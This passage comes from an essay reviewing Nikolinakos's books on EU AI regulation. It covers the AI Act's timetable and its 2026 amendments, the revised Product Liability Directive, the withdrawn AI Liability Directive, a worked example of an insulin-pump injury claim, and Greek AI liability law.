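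Smuha and Yeung connect those provisions to the popularity of ChatGPT, but the dates don't really fit. According to their footnote, the Council's text is from 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021. The Parliament did have time to react, and it added requirements on risk assessment and transparency for the underlying models.

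The adopted Act has a chapter on these models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing the models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

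Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see the new chapter as a move from reactive to proactive regulation, though they question whether its rules are enforceable and will last. The chapter also departs from the scheme of risk levels that Nikolinakos analysed. The same chatbot may write a poem or rank job applicants, so its maker cannot say in advance which risk level applies. The chapter therefore regulates the model itself, whatever people later use it for.

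### The Act in 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages, and the EU has already postponed the most demanding ones. Much of the delay came from technical standards, which the book covers in section 8.8. The law is vague about, for example, how representative data must be. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in the details, and authorities then presume that a company following an official standard complies with the law. The standards were late. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), explains that many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late too.

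The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated the AI amendments from a larger package so that they would take effect before the high-risk rules did. They did so with six days to spare, on 27 July 2026. The timetable is now as follows:

- **2 February 2025:** the original bans
- **2 August 2025:** duties for new general-purpose models
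- **2 August 2026:** transparency duties, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models
- **2 December 2026:** two new bans, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content
- **2 December 2027:** rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, instead of 2 August 2026
- **2 August 2028:** rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, instead of 2 August 2027

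The new bans cover AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. They also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably produce such material with it and its maker has not taken reasonable precautions.

Other amendments loosen the rules. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. Machinery that contains AI has moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the law on machines. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

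Anyone who has to comply with the Act in 2026 needs a newer guide than the 2023 book. The book is more useful to a lawyer arguing over what an unclear provision means, because it compares the drafts and explains who wanted which wording.

The delay also gives companies a reason to release AI systems early and then change them as little as possible. If the company in the example starts selling its ranking software before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to the software until its design changes significantly. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030 in any case. AI products change quickly, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but some employers could be using software outside the high-risk rules well into the 2030s.

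## The 2024 book on liability for harm caused by AI

Nikolinakos's *Adapting the EU Civil Liability Regime to the Digital Age* covers liability law, on which compensation for people harmed by AI systems depends. A company that breaks the AI Act may be fined, but the fine does not go to the people its system has harmed. Springer published the 637-page e-book on 18 October 2024, fifteen months after his book on the AI Act.

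The last two chapters before the conclusions cover two directives that the Commission proposed in September 2022, the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive. The book discusses the version of the Product Liability Directive that the Parliament approved in March 2024, after agreeing the text with the Council. The two institutions signed that directive on 23 October, five days after the book came out. The AI Liability Directive had made little progress by then, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

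### Why victims struggle to prove a claim

Most accident claims in Europe are fault-based, so the victim has to prove that someone acted carelessly or wrongfully and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness or wrongdoing. Since 1985 the EU has applied a form of strict liability to manufacturers of defective products.

According to the publisher's description, the book treats fault-based rules as a poor fit for AI because AI systems are autonomous and opaque. An autonomous system may cause damage through an act that no human decided on. When the system is also opaque, the victim may be unable to show how a developer's carelessness led to a particular output.

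The 1985 directive has other gaps. It does not clearly treat software as a product. Someone who buys from a foreign manufacturer through an online marketplace may find nobody in the EU to sue. The directive does not cover lost data, and it excludes property damage worth less than about €500. The victim also has to prove the defect and its link to the damage, which is hard with a complex product.

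The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) identifies much the same problems with fault-based rules as Nikolinakos does. This diagnosis is plausible, but it was largely a prediction. The Commission relied mostly on expert studies and a consultation with 233 responses, and it acknowledged that the AI products most likely to endanger the public were not yet widely on sale.

### The remedy the Commission postponed

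A simpler remedy was to make the operator of a risky AI system strictly liable for the harm it does. The Parliament proposed this for high-risk systems in October 2020, along with compulsory insurance. Operators of other AI systems would have had to pay unless they could prove they had taken proper care. Nikolinakos gives the proposal its own chapter.

Another chapter covers the Commission's consultation of 2021 and 2022. Consumer groups, academics and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with insurance, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission that the existing rules worked well and that changing them could hold back AI in Europe.

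The Commission compromised by proposing to make fault-based claims easier to prove and to reconsider strict liability five years after countries had transposed the directive. It also proposed to update the strict liability rules for products.

The AI Liability Directive would have kept each country's own definition of fault and changed only the rules of evidence. Victims, whether individuals or companies, could have used it against anyone at fault, including a business that used AI carelessly.

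The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the final version of the revised Product Liability Directive, is narrower. It applies mainly to manufacturers and importers, and only individuals can claim compensation. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and the loss of private data. Software counts as a product, even if customers use it only through the cloud.

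### An overdose from an insulin pump

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with diabetes wears a pump whose AI software reads her blood sugar and decides how much insulin to release. One night it releases far too much. She faints, falls and breaks her hip. The manufacturer had trained the software almost entirely on data from younger patients, but she does not know this yet. If she sues the manufacturer, she has to prove the following:

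| | Ordinary fault-based claim | Fault-based claim under the AI Liability Directive | Claim under the revised Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless or wrongful conduct | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer defies an order to disclose evidence | No |
| A defect in the pump | No | No | Yes, unless the court presumes it |
| What led to the overdose | Yes, that the manufacturer's fault did | Only that the fault is reasonably likely to have influenced it | Yes, that the defect did, unless the court presumes the link to her injury |
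| That the overdose caused her injury | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the court presumes the link |

In a fault-based claim, she first has to find out about the training data. The AI Act requires the manufacturer of a high-risk system to document its data but gives her no right to see the documents. Under the AI Liability Directive, she could have asked for them before suing and gone to court for them if the manufacturer refused. She would have needed enough facts to make her claim plausible, and the judge would have had to protect trade secrets.

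With the documents, she could have argued that the manufacturer broke the AI Act's rules on training data. The court would then have presumed that the poor data led to the overdose, if this was reasonably likely. She would still have needed medical evidence that the overdose caused the fall.

The manufacturer could have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the software chose the same dose after training on older patients' data. It could also have avoided the presumption by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission meant this exception to reward companies that keep good records and share them, but it could have worked against a victim who had managed to get good evidence.

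Under the revised Product Liability Directive, she does not have to prove carelessness. She has to show that the pump was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which should not be too hard if it gave her an overdose in normal use. The court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage or that the pump failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

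If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot defend itself by saying that the software learned the dangerous behaviour after the sale. However, it escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could become the main dispute about AI that keeps learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, which suggests that courts should read the defence narrowly. Countries may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

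She would probably choose the product claim. It would cover her medical costs and, if national law allows, her pain and suffering, but not the price of the pump. The AI Liability Directive would have mattered more if the pump had not been defective but her clinic had ignored the instructions, because the clinic did not make the pump.

### Harm outside the product rules

A job applicant whom biased software ranks too low has no claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count as damage. The applicant can still sue under national law, but without the directive's help with evidence.

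The AI Liability Directive could have helped, since it covered any damage that national law compensates, and the Commission mentioned discrimination. But the directive's preamble excluded cases where AI only gave advice and a person made the decision. An employer could have argued that a recruiter looked at the ranking before rejecting anyone, and the AI Act's rule on human oversight would often have supported that argument. The Commission reasoned that victims in such cases can trace the harm to a human decision, but that does little to help an applicant who cannot tell how far the recruiter relied on the ranking.

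### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme of 11 February 2025. It confirmed the decision at a meeting on 16 July and published the formal notice on 6 October, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post by EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers. Its official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement between the EU institutions. The Commission said it would consider whether to make a new proposal or try another approach.

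The politics had also changed. The technology industry was pushing for simpler rules, the IAPP reported. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* mentions pressure from large technology companies after the 2024 American election, but adds that the directive's future had always been uncertain.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the proposed directive. The Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*, records that the internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary in May 2025 and wanted the Parliament to reject it. Axel Voss, the member in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", according to the law firm Wiggin.

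There was a reasonable case for waiting, since the revised Product Liability Directive already covered software and nobody knew yet how well it would work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued instead that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive did allow countries to keep rules more favourable to victims. But without it, each country still has its own fault-based rules and can write new ones for AI, so her argument supports a single EU regulation better than it supports having no EU law at all.

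In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) argued for a separate law but against the one the Commission had proposed. In his view, the revised Product Liability Directive still leaves victims with expensive and uncertain lawsuits. It keeps the basic structure of the 1985 version, which victims seldom used. Judges also have wide discretion over when to presume a defect, so similar cases could end differently in different countries.

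He gives the example of a self-driving car that hits a guard rail because its software fails. The car may be the most valuable thing damaged, but its owner cannot recover the cost of that damage from the manufacturer under the directive. This is a gap, although the owner may have a claim under the sales contract or an insurance policy.

His example of diagnostic software is less convincing. He argues that software that misses a lesion performs badly but is not unsafe, and so may not be defective. However, the directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and its preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. A patient could argue that software for finding tumours is similar.

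Bertolini thought that the AI Liability Directive would have added complicated procedures for little benefit, and he preferred withdrawing it to keeping it unchanged. He most favoured strict liability for high-risk AI, ideally in a regulation, with one operator responsible to the victim. That operator would control the system and profit from it, and could buy insurance and recover money from others in the supply chain.

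He had recommended much the same approach to the Parliament in 2020, so the study restates his position as well as responding to the new directive. The approach would help the pump patient, who would no longer need to prove a defect. It would also make the definition of high-risk AI more important, because a victim's rights would depend on whether the system counted as high-risk.

Nikolinakos's preference between these options is harder to establish. In its description of the book, his publisher warns that the new rules may increase the risk of litigation, and ties their success to fair compensation and continued innovation. The warning is useful to companies, but the aim of compensation and innovation is as general as the one in the description of his 2023 book.

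### What applies in Greece

In their 2025 guide to Greek technology law, Nikolinakos and two fellow partners wrote that Greece handles AI liability case by case under existing laws. Law 2251/1994 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. For other claims, the Civil Code requires proof of fault, an unlawful act and causation, and the guide noted that autonomous systems make fault harder to attribute. It added that the general liability insurance IT service providers usually hold can cover AI systems.

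They also wrote that the new EU directive would replace Law 2251/1994 by December 2026. This is slightly oversimplified, because Greece has to transpose the directive into its own law, and the 1994 law covers consumer protection generally. The deadline is 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date, so as of early December no court has applied them. If the patient's pump was on the market before then, her claim would normally come under the old rules.

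Greece has had some of its own AI rules since 2022. Law 4961/2022 requires public bodies to assess the effects of their algorithms. Medium and large companies must keep a register of their AI systems and disclose the decision-making parameters of those that affect employees or consumers. This information could help someone who suspects that software treated them unfairly, although the duties do not create a right to compensation.

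For physical risks, Greece relies more on advance permission. A company needs approval from EETT to deliver post by drone. Driverless vehicles may run only in research pilots, on fixed routes and at no more than 30 km/h, and the municipal council has to agree. A legally designated driver must also supervise each vehicle, so if it injures someone, a court can examine the conduct of at least one identifiable person.
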